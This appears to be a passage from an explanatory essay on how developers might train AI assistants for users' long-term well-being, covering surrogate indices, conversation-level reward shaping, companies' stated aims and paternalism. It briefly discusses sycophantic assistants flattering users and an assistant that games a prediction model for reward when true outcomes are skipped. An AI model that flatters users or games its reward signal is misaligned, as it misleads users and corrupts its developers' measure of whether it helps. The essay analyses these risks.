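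Economists have a similar problem with job-training schemes, which may affect people's employment for decades. A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome, as tumour size may stand in for survival in a cancer trial. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. They need an older set of data that records both early and late outcomes, and a new experiment in which only the early outcomes are known so far. From the older data they estimate

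$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

Here $Y$ is the late outcome, $S$ is the early outcomes, and $X$ is facts about a person that the treatment could not have changed, such as their age. The formula gives the average late outcome for people with particular values of $s$ and $x$. Researchers use this average as the predicted late outcome for each person in the new experiment, then compare the average prediction in the two groups.

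Suppose the older data cover people who faced a career decision. Their life satisfaction five years later was 0.1 points higher for each extra month of savings they had after six weeks, and 0.2 points higher for each extra point on a scale of how clear they felt about their plans. A new version of the assistant raises average savings by half a month and clarity by 0.1 points. The predicted effect on life satisfaction is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.07 points, which the developer can calculate after six weeks instead of waiting five years.

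Besides random assignment, or something close to it, the method needs two assumptions:

- **Surrogacy.** Among people with the same early outcomes and background, knowing which version they used tells you nothing more about their late outcome.
- **Comparability.** Early outcomes predict the late one in the same way in the older data and in the new experiment.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both as requiring a stable relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes. A flattering assistant could easily change this relationship. In the older data, people may have felt clear about their plans because they had thought them through. If flattery makes people feel clear when they have not, two users who give identical answers after six weeks will have different long-term outcomes depending on which assistant they used, so surrogacy fails. It also fails if the assistant affects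 the long-term outcome through something nobody measured. Athey and colleagues mention that smaller school classes may raise later earnings through skills that test scores do not measure. Researchers cannot detect the failure from the new experiment's data while the long-term outcome is still unknown.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training experiment that had followed people for nine years. They treated one of its locations, Riverside, as the new experiment and hid its long-term results. They then estimated the programme's effect on employment there, using data from three other locations and Riverside's first six quarters of outcomes. Their estimate was close to the effect observed over the full nine years. The result is impressive, although early employment is an unusually direct predictor of later employment. They suggest building a library of surrogates that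 have worked for particular kinds of programme.

Businesses have also used the method to decide which customers to target. In the field test in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), using a surrogate index to assign price discounts did about as well as using actual revenue over 18 months. Using short-term revenue did no better than existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison with actual revenue had little statistical power.

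Their workshop identified several reasons why surrogates often fail online. People with more free time are more active both now and later, so past data can exaggerate how much extra activity now increases activity later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such errors can even hide cases where engagement rises early but retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. A surrogate formula that works for notifications may also mislead a team changing how it ranks posts.

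A permanent change to a product also keeps affecting people after the early measurements, which violates the surrogacy assumption. This is a serious problem for an assistant that people use every day. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even if a company uses it only to check its surrogates. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so no data can yet link a chatbot's early effects to how its users' lives went over several decades.

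### Training on whole conversations

A less ambitious option is to train on conversations instead of single replies. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a user who keeps asking whether someone is losing interest in them. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the truth. Ratings of single replies would not penalise this repetition.

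They suggest several signals that could capture such patterns. The least demanding would score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or see another person's side. Researchers would still have to check that these scores predict outcomes people care about. The most demanding would compare whole conversations, or series of them, by how much regret or clarity people later reported.

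In between, a developer could train a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation, and reward each reply for how much it changes the prediction:

$$r_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here $\Phi(s_t)$ is the predicted outcome just before reply $t$. Suppose the model predicts how well the user with the secure job will be doing in three months, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Event | Prediction or outcome afterwards | Reward |
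|---|---|---|
| Conversation starts | 50 | |
| Assistant asks about savings | 56 | +6 |
| Assistant gives a muddled answer about pensions | 54 | −2 |
| Assistant suggests talking to their partner | 61 | +7 |
| Three months pass, and the user reports 40 | 40 | −21 |

The rewards add up to −10, which is the actual outcome minus the first prediction. The assistant cannot affect the first prediction, so it can raise the total only by improving the actual outcome. Each reply still gets its own feedback before the outcome is known. This method is a version of potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999 that can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. If the developer skips the last row to avoid waiting three months, the total becomes +11, and the assistant does best by getting high predictions from the prediction model. Anderson and colleagues point out that shaping helps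 to assign credit but not to choose the right outcome.

Even a judgement of a whole conversation covers very little of a life. Meta's model for predicting hearts could read up to ten earlier turns, but it predicted the reaction to only one reply. A rating of the entire chat would cover more, but the user would give it before acting on the conversation, for example by resigning or asking for a pay rise. Comparing two users' chats over several months would come closer to judging a life, but the users would also differ in their jobs, families and health, so the developer would again need very large groups.

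### What companies say they aim at

In August 2025, about three months after withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for". It said it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness and introduced reminders to take a break. It also said that if someone asks whether to leave their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of giving an answer. OpenAI's overall test is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. A caring onlooker may well judge better than a user who has just enjoyed praise, but would still be predicting the effects instead of measuring them.

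In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user" as well as what the user wants right now. They accept users' reliance on Claude if the users would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve might not endorse relying on Claude. Claude can also give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other sources of support. Relying on what users would endorse on reflection is close to using their considered judgement, except that Claude has to guess what that judgement would be.

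The companies have described the following aims and signals:

| Company | Aim | Signals it has described |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users do what they came to do, and ChatGPT is useful over the long term | In training: correctness, safety and user approval, among others. In monitoring: return visits |
| Anthropic | Users flourish in the long term and would endorse their reliance on reflection | In training: synthetic data and ranking of replies, both based on the constitution |
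| Meta | The chatbot offers users "utility, delight, and trust" | In Han and colleagues' experiments: annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety, and predicted hearts |

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses its constitution to rank replies. Ranking replies this way requires a judgement about which one would serve the user better in the long run, but nobody has to check whether it did. The method is therefore closer to far-sighted approval than to training on outcomes, and it can be only as good as the foresight behind the ranking. In *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document.

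Companies may also use signals they have not described, so the table does not prove that any of them ignores later outcomes. But a company's stated concern for users' long-term interests is no evidence that it trains on those outcomes.

### Two proposals for a longer view

Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible mode, trained and tested for long-term well-being, that users can switch on. Users would also choose the assistant's role. For the user with the secure job, a "concierge" would write the resignation letter, a "collaborator" would work through the options with them, and a "coach" might ask why they had not told their partner. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

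With users' permission, the provider would ask them about the decision days or weeks later and give them established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction With Life Scale. It would first use the answers to test the assistant, and would train on them only after researchers had validated them. The provider would also state what each mode was optimised for and repeat the tests after major updates.

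Denton and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, call the reliance on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". They propose "long-horizon alignment" instead, which would consider how months or years of AI use affect people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of who they are, as well as society as a whole. They do not want to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. They say developers should find out when short-term and long-term aims conflict, and be open about whose welfare they are promoting and over what period.

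An optional mode for individuals would cover only part of this. A coach could make its user much happier while the user's partner paid the mortgage alone, and the partner would never have chosen the mode or received the survey. Neither group has built the kind of system it proposes, and both proposals still depend on measurements that nobody has shown to work for this purpose.

### Paternalism and the choice of a target

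Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Anderson and colleagues compare a good assistant to a therapist, a mentor and a parent who refuses a child's requests for sweets. The parent is a poor comparison, because adults have not put a chatbot in charge of them. A personal trainer would be a better one, because people hire trainers to push them, know roughly what they are agreeing to and can leave.

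Users can choose the mode, see the reasons for its responses and overrule it, which answers much of the objection that it is paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues admit that some paternalism remains, since default settings and labels can steer people, and few would feel comfortable switching off something called "well-being". A voluntary mode may also have too little influence, because the people who most enjoy flattery may be the least likely to give it up. In one trial, slightly more than half of the participants chose to keep the affirming chatbot.

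It is also unclear what the mode should maximise. Anderson and colleagues use "well-being" broadly, to include long-term functioning as well as pleasant feelings, without committing to one philosophical theory. That is reasonable in an argument for better measurement, but developers need a specific target for training. If one version of an assistant makes people's days more pleasant and another makes their lives more meaningful to them, the developer has to decide how to weigh the two. Denton and colleagues add that standards of well-being differ between cultures. Life satisfaction is also a problematic target, because people get used to improvements and a system might raise satisfaction by lowering expectations.

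One way round this is to let each user set the target. The assistant could ask the user with the secure job what they would like to be true in three months, and the company could later ask whether it was. The user might want to have made a decision without falling out with anyone. This avoids imposing a theory of well-being, but a system trained to maximise the share of goals people reach would be rewarded for talking them into easy ones. It might also discourage people from changing their goals, even when they have good reasons to.

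Following up with people raises privacy concerns because it means learning about their lives. Anderson and colleagues reply that providers should collect only a little information, from people who agree to give it, and that companies already optimise for engagement without much outside scrutiny. Privacy is a stronger objection to training on outcomes than to testing with them, because training requires more personal information. A company can compare two versions of an assistant using only each person's survey score and which version they used. But to reward particular replies, it must link the score to what the person said in private, perhaps about their marriage or their debts.

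The most fundamental alternative is to leave long-term judgement to the user, who knows far more about their own life than the assistant does and will live with the result. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to respect users' right to decide about matters within their own lives, and OpenAI wants ChatGPT to guide people rather than decide for them. On this view, an assistant should give accurate information, mention the serious risks and then help with whatever the user chooses. A rater can check much of that immediately. The question about savings would be good advice because it raises something the user needs to consider, whether or not they end up happier.

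This seems right for most single decisions. It works less well for effects that build up slowly, because users can't consider what they don't notice. For example, nobody can see from their own chats that an assistant is making thousands of people slightly less satisfied with their friends. A company could find this out with a large trial and tell its users, who could then decide whether they minded.

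### When an immediate rating is enough

Many tasks don't require training on long-term outcomes. Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preferences as a reasonable target for coding, summarising, finding information and many other kinds of work. Someone who asks for a summary can compare it with the original, and someone who asks for a formula can check whether it works in the spreadsheet. Asking about their well-being three months later would give less clear feedback, because their answers would also reflect everything else that had happened to them.

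Applying long-term aims is also risky when people have not asked for them. For example, someone who wants a formula before a meeting does not want a lesson in spreadsheets. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that put long-term well-being first might seem intrusive or moralising, and they would keep the ordinary mode in place.

The type of task isn't always a reliable guide, though. Code that runs today may be hard for a colleague to change next year, and a student who asked for it may have wanted to learn to write it. A single conversation can contain both kinds of request. If the user with the secure job asks for a resignation letter, they can judge at once whether it is polite, gives the right leaving date and sounds like them. A high rating for the letter is good evidence that the assistant wrote it well, but a developer should not count it as evidence that the advice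 to resign was good.
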